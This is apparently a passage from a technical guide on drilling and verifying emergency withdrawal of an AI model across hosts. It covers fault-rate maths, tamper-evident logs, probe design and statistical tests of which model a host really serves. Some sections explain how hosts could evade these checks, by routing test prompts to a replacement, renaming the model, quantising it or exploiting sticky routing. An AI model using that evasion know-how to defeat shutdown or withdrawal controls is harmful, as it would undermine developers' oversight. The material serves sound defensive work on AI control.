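If 20 paths each develop a fault once every two years on average (N = 20, λ = 0.5), together they develop ten faults a year, or about one every five weeks. These inputs are illustrative, as there appears to be no published fault rate for AI hosts.

| Time between drills | Average chance that one given path works | Average chance that all 20 work | Average number of faulty paths |
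|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.79 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| Three months | 0.94 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| One month | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| One week | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

With a yearly drill, any single host would probably carry out the command, but the developer would have only a one-in-ten chance of stopping all of them on the first attempt. Requiring every host to stop on the first attempt is appropriate if gateways can send customers to any host still running.

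Industrial safety engineers use the same reasoning for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which may stay open for years and then have to close immediately. They test the valves at fixed intervals to reveal hidden faults, a practice called proof testing. For a single device with rare faults, they often estimate the average chance of failure as λT/2, because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half an interval on average. This approximation works well for one command path tested monthly, where it gives about 2%. For 20 paths tested yearly, it would give a 500% chance that at least one has failed, so the full formula is necessary.

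N, λ and T appear in the formula only as a product, so a developer that doubles its number of hosts must test twice as often to keep the same odds. Halving the fault rate helps as much as halving the interval, and good design can lower the rate. For example, if OpenAI's Control Room becomes unavailable, the software refuses all requests that depend on it. Researchers would notice within minutes, so this kind of breakdown can't stay hidden until an emergency, although the same design wouldn't reveal an outdated phone number.

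After a few drills a developer can replace the illustrative rate with its own. In the example above, 3 of 20 paths failed. If all 20 had worked three months earlier, the estimated rate is −ln(17/20) / 0.25, or about 0.65 faults per path per year. At that rate, the average chance that all paths work would be about 0.30 with quarterly drills and 0.61 with monthly ones. Three faults are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could easily be half or double this one.

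The assumption of independence is questionable because hosts share some parts of the command path. If the developer's signing key expires, all 20 hosts may reject the command. With yearly drills, the average chance that all paths work rises from 0.10 to 0.79 in the extreme case where every fault affects all paths at once, but no host would respond in the remaining 21% of cases. The developer should test shared parts like the key separately and often, which it can do without inconveniencing any host.

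The formula also assumes that each drill reveals every fault and that repairs are immediate. A stand-in will miss some faults. Suppose it misses one in ten, which in the example means one missed fault a year across the 20 paths. After two years of monthly drills, the chance that no missed faults have built up is e^(−2), or about 0.14. Including the faults that the drill can find, the chance that all 20 paths work falls to about 0.10, the same as for yearly drills that reveal every fault. Finding the missed faults would require a more realistic test, such as an occasional brief withdrawal of the real model, rather than more frequent drills with the stand-in.

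Easier tests run between drills can still raise the odds that every path works. Suppose a contact test can find half of all faults, those involving people and phone numbers, and the developer runs the stand-in drill every three months. Adding a monthly contact test, which takes some phone calls, raises the average chance that all 20 paths work from 0.37 to 0.47.

The drill schedule also matters less than the formula implies, because emergencies don't come at random moments. Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday and had to withdraw it that Friday. A quarterly drill would almost certainly have missed those three days, when some command paths for the new model may never have been used. The first test is therefore best run before launch, when hosts have installed the model but no customers depend on it. After that, the developer should retest a path whenever a host adds a region, an address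 or a supplier.

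## Logging the command and probing each host from outside

During a drill, the developer knows when it sent the command, each host knows when its staff acted, and an outside tester can see when requests stop working. A log combines these times, with one row for each host. The example below shows one such row, displayed vertically, for the invented cloud platform that acknowledged a command at 12:15 and finished enforcing it at 13:05.

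| Field | Entry (UTC) | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Host and model | Cloud platform, three regions, every name of the model | Developer |
| Sent | 12:10:00 | Developer |
| Received | 12:10:04 | Host's message system |
| Acknowledged | 12:15:20 | Host's engineer, with a digital signature |
| Enforced | 12:38:05, 12:51:40 and 13:05:10, by region | Host |
| First failed probe | 12:38:30 | Tester |
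| Last successful probe | 13:04:30 | Tester |
| Who acted | Engineer on duty, without a manager's approval | Host |
| What they did | Revoked access for all customers, one region at a time; left queued batch jobs alone | Host |

The decision time, 12:00, is the same for every host, so it goes at the top of the log. The gaps between the other times show where a command path is slow. Here the message took four seconds to arrive, the engineer took about five minutes to respond, and the host took another 50 minutes to carry out the command, so reaching the engineer faster would save little time.

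The first failed probe came 26 minutes before the last successful one because the regions stopped at different times. A tester who stopped probing after the first failure would have recorded the stop far too early, so the log needs both times.

Hosts should record when a change finished as well as when it began. In September 2025, Anthropic repaired a fault that had sent some requests to the wrong servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company deployed the fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platform and Google's Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. An emergency withdrawal should go much faster, but a log entry that read only "deployed" would still leave unclear whether the change had started or finished.

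Google's cloud outage in June 2025 shows why the log needs separate infrastructure. Google's engineers disabled the failing part of the software with an emergency switch, or "red button". *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Google's timeline, in which the switch was ready after about 25 minutes and its rollout finished within 40. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that the largest region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Google posted its first public incident report about an hour after the crashes started, a delay the BTW Media article attributes to the status page's dependence on the affected cloud. A developer that keeps its log and probes on a cloud that is also withdrawing the model could lose its records for the same reason.

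All the clocks have to agree too. If the host's clock runs two minutes slow, the log may show the host receiving the command before the developer sent it. Computers can keep their clocks within a fraction of a second of each other by checking a shared time service. The developer can also measure the difference by exchanging a message with the host. Suppose it sends a message at 12:00:00, the host's clock shows 12:02:01 when the message arrives and the reply leaves, and the reply gets back at 12:00:02:

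clock difference = ((arrival − sending) + (reply sent − reply received)) / 2 = (121 + 119) / 2 = 120 seconds

The host's clock is two minutes fast, assuming the message and the reply took equally long. The developer should measure the offset before and after the drill, because clocks drift.

### Signed acknowledgements and protected logs

After a failed withdrawal, a developer and a host may disagree about what the host acknowledged. Digital signatures can settle most of these disputes. The host keeps a secret key and gives the developer a matching public key. The host's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of the acknowledgement, and the developer uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If anybody later changes "two regions" to "three regions" in the text, the check fails.

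The signed text should include the command's ID, the model names, the regions and the time, so that nobody can pass off an old acknowledgement as a reply to a new command. A valid signature shows that somebody with the host's key sent the message, but the host may not have acted, or may have acted in fewer regions than the message claims.

The log also needs protection, because an employee whose team missed a 13:00 deadline might change 13:05 to 12:55. Software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one used in the next entry. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the host should send the latest hash to the developer and the tester every few minutes, giving them copies that a rewritten log would not match.

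None of this prevents an engineer from entering a wrong time, which is one reason to send probes. The host can inspect every machine and queue, but an engineer may have logged what they meant to do rather than what happened. Probes show what a customer gets, though only for the requests the tester sends. If the host reports enforcement at 12:40 and a probe gets an answer at 12:52, somebody needs to find out which machine answered.

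### Which requests to send

Each probe tests one combination of account, region, address and model name. A host with three regions, two addresses and two names for the model needs 12 probes per account, or 24 for two accounts. The accounts should differ in ways that might affect access. For example, one might belong to a large business and another to a subscriber on an annual plan, since GitHub exempted some annual subscribers from a model retirement. The host shouldn't be able to recognise the testers' accounts, because its staff might cut those off first.

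A gateway needs one probe that uses its default settings, which shows what most customers get, and a separate probe for each provider behind it. The separate probes are needed because the default one could keep succeeding without showing which provider still has the model.

Testers should start probing before the command goes out, because they can't tell whether the command worked on a route that was already failing. With each probe, they should also request a different model from the same account at the same moment, as a control. If both models fail, the account or the whole service probably has a problem. In June, Anthropic left its other models running, so Opus 4.8 could have served as a control for Fable 5. The control wouldn't have exposed a fault limited to Fable 5, such as the one APIYI reported on Bedrock the day before the order, but earlier probes would have.

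Testers should also keep checking chats, agents and long answers started before the command, and keep using temporary credentials the host issued before it. A host that streams a long answer sends the text in pieces as the model produces it. Anthropic's *HTTP errors* warns that a streamed answer can end in an error after the server has already returned 200, the web's code for success. Software that records only the first code would therefore miss a host cutting off the answer, so the log should include the time of the last piece of text.

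Testers should save the full response to each probe, including any identifier. The refusal in Willison's log included a request number, which Anthropic could presumably use to find the event in its own records.

### How to read the responses

An explicit message that the host has withdrawn the model is the clearest result, and other responses need more careful interpretation. The codes in this table follow Anthropic's documentation, and other hosts may use them differently.

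| Response | Possible meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error that mentions the withdrawal | The host has withdrawn the model on this route | Count it as a refusal |
| 404, not found | Withdrawal, or a wrong model name | Check that the same request worked before the command |
| 403, no permission | Withdrawal, or a problem with the account | Try the control model and another account |
| 429, rate limit | The tester sent too many requests | Slow down and repeat |
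| 500, 504, 529 or no reply | A fault, a timeout or an overload | Treat as inconclusive and repeat |
| Stored answer | The gateway replied from its cache | Repeat with the cache off |
| New answer | The model is still available, or another model replaced it | Check which model answered |

Client software can obscure these results by retrying failed requests. Anthropic's client software retries connection errors, rate limits and server errors twice by default, with a growing pause between attempts. One log entry could therefore represent three requests, so testers should turn retries off.

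A gateway may also store whole answers and return them when the same request comes again. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* describes an optional cache that keeps answers for five minutes by default and up to 24 hours. A cached answer has a new identifier and timestamp, so it looks newly generated, but a header marks it as a "HIT" and the count of tokens used is zero. The cache is separate for each API key, so a tester who never turned it on shouldn't encounter it.

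Cloudflare's *Caching* describes a similar option that can keep answers for up to a month. By default, it returns a stored answer only for an identical request, so adding a few random words to each probe avoids the cache. But a customer can give different requests the same label so that they share one stored answer, and then random words don't help. Testers on that gateway should use the header that skips the cache.

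A stored answer doesn't show that the model is still running. Stored answers may still matter if the developer withdrew the model because its answers help people build weapons, since a gateway could keep returning them for weeks. The developer should log stored answers separately and tell hosts beforehand whether they must delete them.

Fallbacks cause the opposite mistake of believing that a withdrawn model is still answering. In June, Notion switched Custom Agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to the notice copied by IsDown. A probe that only checked for a reply would have recorded Fable 5 as available. When a host doesn't announce the switch, testers need statistical tests of the model's identity.

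### How the interval between probes limits precision

If all of a host's servers stop together, the stop happened between the last answer and the next refusal. That window was 61 seconds for Willison's account. The thinkBOLD monitor checked every five minutes, so it could date a stop only to within about five minutes.

The gap between probes matters most near the deadline. If a host has 60 minutes to stop, and a probe succeeds at minute 58 but the next fails at minute 63, the host may have stopped in time or up to three minutes late. Recording minute 63 as the stop time keeps a late host from passing, but may fail a host that stopped at minute 59. More frequent probes around the deadline reduce that risk.

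When servers stop at different times, probes get a mix of answers and refusals, so one refusal is weak evidence that every server has stopped. In 2012, a single missed server did serious damage to a financial firm.

### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage whose automated router ran on eight servers, splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to the markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong.

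In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its servers in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which left a fault that stayed dormant for seven years.

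The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Then, while searching for the cause of the failure, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

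Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC concluded in its order that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. In a model withdrawal, a second engineer at the host could compare the list of servers with the list of completed changes. The developer can't do this on machines it has no access to, so it has to require the check by contract and send its own probes.

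Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million because of an earlier test. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using that data when trading began on Monday. A drill log should therefore stay open until someone has removed the test agents, restored the settings and recorded both steps.

### The chance of missing a server

Suppose that a share p of a host's servers still answers, and that the host sends each probe to a server chosen at random. One probe gets a refusal with probability 1 − p. If the probes are independent, the chance that all n of them get refusals, and so miss the fault, is:

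chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)^n

If one server in eight is still answering, a single probe misses it 87.5% of the time, and ten probes all miss it 26% of the time. The tester needs 23 probes to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. This follows from n > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where n is the number of probes and p is the fraction of servers still answering.

If the servers handle different amounts of traffic, p is the share of requests that reach a server still answering. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, which didn't involve a withdrawal, gives an idea of how small that share can be. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, and Anthropic published the percentages. The table shows how many independent probes would give a 95% chance of finding faults of those sizes.

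| Share of requests affected | Example | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Anthropic's fault in its worst hour | 18 |
| 12.5% | One server in eight | 23 |
| 1% | One server in a hundred | 299 |
| 0.8% | Anthropic's fault when it began | 373 |
| 0.18% | The fault's peak on Bedrock | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% | Upper limit for the fault on Vertex AI | About 750,000 |

Probes can reliably find a missed region or a missed server in a small group, but they are a poor way to find one missed machine among thousands. To find that machine, the host has to check its own list.

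Small leftovers can also give users more access than p indicates. Suppose one in eight of a host's servers still answers, and the rest return an error that customers' software treats as temporary. With two automatic retries, each request gets three attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33%.

Finding a partial fault also takes time. Sending 23 probes takes about 23 minutes at one a minute, and almost two hours at one every five minutes. To time the stop to the nearest minute, a tester would have to send all 23 probes every minute.

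### When probes keep reaching the same server

The calculation assumes that each probe has a fresh chance of reaching any server. Many hosts deliberately prevent this so that they can use prompt caching. A server that has processed the start of a long prompt can keep the intermediate results and reuse them for the next request that begins the same way, but only if that request reaches the same machine. Unlike returning a stored answer, prompt caching still requires the model to compute a reply.

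OpenAI chooses a machine partly by current load and partly by a hash of the prompt's opening. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* describes the same method for Azure, where the hash typically covers the first 256 tokens. Cloudflare's *Prompt caching* describes an identifier that customers can attach to send all requests in a session to the same copy of the model. According to OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching*, its gateway returns a conversation to the same provider after it detects a saving. By default, the gateway treats requests from one account for the same model as one conversation if their opening messages match.

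A tester who sends "hi" every minute might therefore test the same server repeatedly. OpenAI and Azure reuse stored results only for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, so a short probe may avoid some of this routing. But a tester can't rely on that. During its 2025 fault, Anthropic found that once a user's request had reached the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too.

If an account always reaches the same server, 23 probes from it reveal no more than one probe would. The chance of missing a single live server among eight stays at 87.5%, so the tester needs 23 accounts that the host has assigned to servers independently.

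Most routing is less strict. Suppose that each probe after the first goes back to the previous server with probability s, and otherwise to a server chosen at random. Then:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − s)p)^(n − 1)

If one server in eight still answers after the shutdown command, 23 probes sent to random servers will miss the fault 5% of the time. The miss rate rises to 66% if each probe has a probability s = 0.9 of going to the same server as the previous probe and is otherwise assigned at random. The tester would then need 229 probes to bring the rate back to 5%. The value of s is invented, because hosts don't publish it.

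Testers can make their probes more independent by using many accounts, starting a new session each time and varying the first words of the prompt. Adding random words only at the end of the prompt would avoid a stored answer but might not change the routing. On OpenRouter, listing the providers in order turns off the gateway's own session routing. Sending probes in bursts may also help, since OpenAI notes that traffic above 15 requests a minute can spill over to other machines.

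### Scoring a drill with twelve hosts

In this invented drill, the developer allows 60 minutes from the decision until the last of twelve hosts has stopped. The developer withdraws a stand-in model, so the traffic column shows each host's share of requests for the main model on a normal day. Each request counts once, under the host the customer contacts.

| Host | Share of traffic | Minutes until stopped | State after 60 minutes |
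|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | 45% | 6 | Stopped |
| Developer's chat app | 15% | 9 | Stopped |
| Cloud A | 16% | 95 | Answers one request in eight |
| Cloud B | 9% | 25 | Stopped |
| Cloud C | 5% | 38 | Stopped |
| Cloud D, a small regional company | 1% | 410 | Answers every request |
| Gateway | 3% | 14 | Stopped |
| Coding tool | 2% | 11 | Stopped |
| Office software | 1% | 16 | Stopped |
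| Customer-service software | 1% | 18 | Stopped |
| Reseller | 1% | 22 | Stopped |
| Search product | 1% | 31 | Stopped |

After an hour, ten of the twelve hosts (83%) have stopped. Cloud A receives 16% of the traffic and still answers an eighth of that, or 2% of the total. Cloud D still answers another 1%, so the developer has stopped 97% of the traffic.

The estimate for Cloud A is rough. If it comes from 5 answers to 40 independent probes, the true share could plausibly be between about 4% and 27%. The share of traffic stopped would then be between about 95% and 98%.

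The median time, halfway between the sixth and seventh fastest hosts, is 20 minutes, a third of the limit, and it would be the same if Cloud D had never stopped. The mean is 58 minutes, also under the limit, but the time to last host is 410 minutes, almost seven hours.

Cloud D's 1% share also understates the problem because it is the share on a normal day. In a real withdrawal, customers of the other hosts would look for another host. If one in twenty of the blocked requests moved to Cloud D and it had enough machines, its traffic would rise almost sixfold.

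For these reasons, the drill should pass only if every listed host passes. A host passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- On every route, the first refusal after the last successful probe comes within 60 minutes of the decision.
- After that, 299 probes, spread over many accounts and with different openings, all get refusals.
- Open sessions, agents and queued jobs have stopped by the deadline too.
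- The host's signed log agrees with the probes, and a second engineer has checked the list of servers.

A host that testers can't probe counts as a failure. A faulty host can still pass the probes. If 1% of its servers still answered, 300 independent probes would miss them all about one time in twenty.

The drill fails under this rule because of Clouds A and D. The other scores can help the developer decide what to repair first, but they shouldn't change the result. Repairing Cloud A would raise the share of hosts stopped to 92% and the share of traffic stopped to 99%, but the time to last host would still be 410 minutes.

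## Checking which model a host is really serving

A refused request shows only that the host no longer accepts that model name. The same weights may still be available there under another name, since renaming a model can take one line in a gateway's settings. A host can also keep the old name but serve a different model, which is a silent fallback if the host doesn't tell the user. Many APIs return a model name with each answer, but the host's software fills in that name, so testers can't rely on it to detect either case.

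Asking the model to identify itself is no better. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times each. The models named at most their family and developer, and they answered questions about their size or other technical details correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a hidden instruction telling other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, those models identified themselves correctly much less often.

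Testers also can't identify a model by matching its answers word for word. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice in two models and sent 100 questions to several APIs and to their own copies of the models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in chips and software. Testers therefore have to compare whole sets of answers statistically.

### Comparing two sets of answers

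The standard method comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). A tester sends the same prompts several times to a host and to a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article that the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They collected 250 answers each from the host and the reference copy, or about ten per prompt.

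The calculation compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages these counts separately for pairs of reference answers, pairs of host answers, and pairs with one of each.

difference = average within reference + average within host − 2 × average between the two

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of the 50 positions on average, and so do two host answers, but a reference answer and a host answer agree at only 12. The difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero.

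Chance also produces small differences, so the tester needs to know how large a difference is suspicious. The tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the difference, repeating the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. If only 12 of the 1,000 random groupings give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012. With a threshold of 5%, the tester would conclude that the host's answers come from a different source.

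In simulations at that threshold, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected typical alterations to a model about three times in four. The alterations were watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in the text) and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory). The test detected every complete swap between models, except within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75% for some pairs. That exception matters for withdrawals because the replacement is often a relative of the withdrawn model, as Opus 4.8 was for Fable 5.

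Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that were available in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one of four Llama models at one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Quantisation or different settings could also explain the differences, so the result doesn't mean that all eleven endpoints were serving a swapped model. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but Perplexity's answers also varied less than usual, which a change of settings might cause.

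### What unofficial resellers served

Zhang and colleagues also bought access from three of the unofficial resellers they had found, then checked 24 endpoints. They used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends specially designed questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The researchers treat a match as evidence of the model's identity, but not proof.

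A reseller that still advertises a withdrawn model may never have had access to it. A developer that finds "Fable 5" on sale a week after its withdrawal should check whether the reseller's answers come from that model before looking for a cloud platform that failed to stop serving it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the two methods are wrong, using six endpoints of their own. Three served the claimed model, and three served a substitute.

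| Method | Same model, wrongly called different | Different model, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

These rates cover only three kinds of substitution. In one, a newer Gemini model replaced an older one, which is the closest of the three to a host moving its customers to a related model.

### Tracking token probabilities

To choose each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities, usually as logarithms, and they carry much more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", ask for one token, and average the probabilities over repeated requests. If the averages shift by more than their usual fluctuation, something behind the API has changed.

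The researchers compared the methods on 290 slightly altered models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, their method ranked the altered one as more suspicious about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 per endpoint with their method and $146 with model equality testing. They also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though no provider confirmed any of them.

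If a host says during a withdrawal that it has replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 but the probabilities haven't changed, Fable 5 is probably still answering. The researchers compared 24 requests with the previous 24. Sending 24 requests takes a day at one an hour, or 24 minutes at one a minute.

Few hosts return token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints that they could reach through OpenRouter. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock among the services that didn't provide them. A developer could ask for them in its contracts with hosts. But a shift in the probabilities doesn't prove that the model changed, because a software update can also cause one.

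### Testing for the withdrawn model

All these methods were designed for customers checking whether they are getting the model they paid for, so a difference indicates a problem. After a withdrawal, a difference from the withdrawn model is the desired result. If model equality testing wrongly finds a difference, the tester clears a host that is still serving the withdrawn model, and if it misses a real one, the tester accuses a host that has already switched.

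If 100 hosts had all replaced the withdrawn model, the 18.67% error rate would make about 19 of them look as if they hadn't. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models are the same, because the tester may have collected too few answers.

The tester can learn more by comparing the host's answers with those of both the withdrawn model and the replacement the host claims to use.

| Compared with the withdrawn model | Compared with the replacement | Likely explanation |
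|---|---|---|
| Different | No difference found | The host has switched |
| No difference found | Different | The withdrawn model is still answering |
| Different | Different | A third model, a mixture of models, or changed settings |
| No difference found | No difference found | Too few answers to tell the two models apart |

To find a model that a host has renamed, the tester has to send the prompts to every model in the host's catalogue. Most will differ clearly from the withdrawn one. LLMmap suits this search better than model equality testing because its questions are designed to reveal large differences between models and are little affected by small ones. A tester could use it to pick out the models that might be the withdrawn one, then collect more answers from them.

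### Why the reference answers come first

The tester has to collect the model's answers before the model is withdrawn, because every host that obeys the command will then stop serving it. The developer could still run a private copy, unless the command was for a full shutdown or required the developer to destroy the weights.

Even then, the private copy might answer differently from the host's version. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers that offered the same open model. Their test distinguished the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in the low-level software that runs the model. A host checked against a private copy could therefore appear to have replaced the model when it had changed nothing.

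It is therefore best to compare a host's answers with its own earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues also suggest for finding changes over time. The tester should collect these reference answers through the same account, region and model name that the later probes will use, and record settings such as the maximum length. For Fable 5, the prompts should avoid cybersecurity, biology and the other subjects on which Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place. The tester also needs reference answers from Opus 4.8 on the same host.

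Products with the model built in need their own reference answers because they usually add a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's text) and often don't let users control the settings. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking a model's identity using only the reasoning summaries that some services display.

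Reference answers go out of date. Chauvin and colleagues suspected 37 changes over a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random, as dormant faults do in the drill calculation, the chance that an endpoint has changed since the tester collected the answers is about 7% after one month and 35% after six. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, a company that hosts open models. Collecting answers at launch and then monthly would have covered even Fable 5's three days.

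### False alarms across many hosts

Suppose 100 hosts have all switched to Opus 4.8, and a tester compares each one's answers with reference answers from that model. With a threshold of 5%, about five hosts will fail by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the tester checks five model names on each host, the expected number of false alarms rises to 25.

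Real failures may be rarer than these false alarms. Suppose that two of the 100 hosts still serve the withdrawn model and the test has a 76% chance of detecting each. The tester can expect 1.5 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so only about one flagged host in four is serving the withdrawn model. A flag is reason enough to phone the host, but not to announce that it disobeyed.

The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues did this when they tested some endpoints with three sets of prompts. For 100 hosts, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But 1,000 random groupings are too few to measure such a small p-value accurately, so the tester would need 10,000 or more. The stricter threshold also makes the test miss more real cases unless the tester collects more answers.

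Another option is to retest the flagged hosts with fresh answers. If the false alarms are due to chance, each of the five falsely flagged hosts has a 5% chance of failing again, so an average of 0.25 will. But the host that really has the model must also fail twice to stay flagged, which has a probability of 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. Retesting also doesn't remove false alarms that have a lasting cause, such as a new system prompt.

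### When only some requests reach the withdrawn model

After a partial withdrawal, a host may send most requests to the replacement and a few to the old model. Comparing the host's answers as a whole with a reference set can miss this. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from full-precision Llama models with answers from quantised versions. When the quantised versions supplied 20% of the answers, model equality testing raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance.

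Zhang, Zhang and Qin designed a test for such mixtures, called IRIS. It asks for random numbers or strings, because models have different habits when they try to be random. The tester first learns which answers are unusual for the expected model, then counts them in the host's output. After a withdrawal, the expected model would be the replacement:

share from the withdrawn model = (f − a) / (q − a)

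Here f is the proportion of the host's answers that are unusual, and a and q are the same proportion for the replacement and the withdrawn model. If f is 14%, a is 2% and q is 60%, the withdrawn model is answering about 21% of requests.

The researchers tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. With 80 requests and 30% of the answers coming from another model, it detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. That average leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of which were closely related, because the test could barely tell them apart. Halving the other model's share doubles the number of requests needed to detect it when the models are easy to distinguish, and quadruples it when they aren't.

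A developer also has the advantage of owning the replacement model's weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the expected model's weights to score how surprising each of a host's answers is. A change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. Anthropic could score a host's answers with Opus 4.8 and look for a few that Fable 5 wrote. The method doesn't need fixed prompts, which a host could learn to recognise.

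The company tested the method on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% mixture of another model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. When the other model was the previous release of the expected one, the results depended on who served it. For longer answers, the method detected a third-party provider's copy 69% of the time but never detected the copy on the developer's own platform. A withdrawn model and its replacement may be just as closely related. All of these results come from the company's own tests.

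### Altered models and copies

A host that quantises the withdrawn model could unintentionally evade model equality testing, because the model's answers would no longer match the reference. Fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own examples, causes the same problem. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. That sensitivity is useful to a customer, but after a withdrawal it could lead a tester to clear a host that still runs a fine-tuned version of the model.

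Changed settings can have a similar effect. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Google's model in the fingerprint test, but they answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A tester using only the exam scores might have concluded that the resellers no longer served the model.

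Some hosts may also try to deceive the tester. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises test prompts and sends only those to the right model. After a withdrawal, a dishonest host could send test prompts to the replacement and keep serving the old model to everyone else. New prompts that look like ordinary requests are harder to recognise, but the tester needs reference answers for each one unless it uses a method like *API-TAIL*.

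Special hardware can certify which software and weights a machine is running. Cai and colleagues found that using it reduced a small Llama model's throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. If Fable 5 were withdrawn, a certificate could show that a particular machine runs Opus 4.8, but not that the host has no other machine running Fable 5. The host would therefore have to certify every machine.

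Distilled models, which a company trains on another model's answers, cause the opposite error. A distilled copy of Fable 5 might answer so much like the original that a tester accuses its host of ignoring the withdrawal, although the host never had Fable 5's weights. Zhang and colleagues warn that a close enough copy could pass both LLMmap and model equality testing, and that such tests can't show whether a substitute is distilled, fine-tuned, quantised or a different version. To find out, the developer would need access to the host's machines or records.

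## What a passed drill does not show

Suppose every host on the developer's list stops within the hour, all the probes get refusals, and the answers that still arrive come from the replacement model. The developer then knows only that those hosts stopped on that day, after that message. Other people may still be running the model, and the same hosts may do worse in a real emergency.

### Weights that anyone can download

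A withdrawal or shutdown command relies on a recipient who has agreed to act on it. People who download a model's weights have usually agreed only to a licence, and the files keep working without any connection to the developer.

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The largest was a further-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Within hours, Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face. In a post on X, reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the files and uploaded them again, and nobody could now remove the model from the internet.

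A few hours were long enough to download even the largest version. Its 141 billion parameters take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and a connection of one gigabit per second can download that in under 40 minutes.

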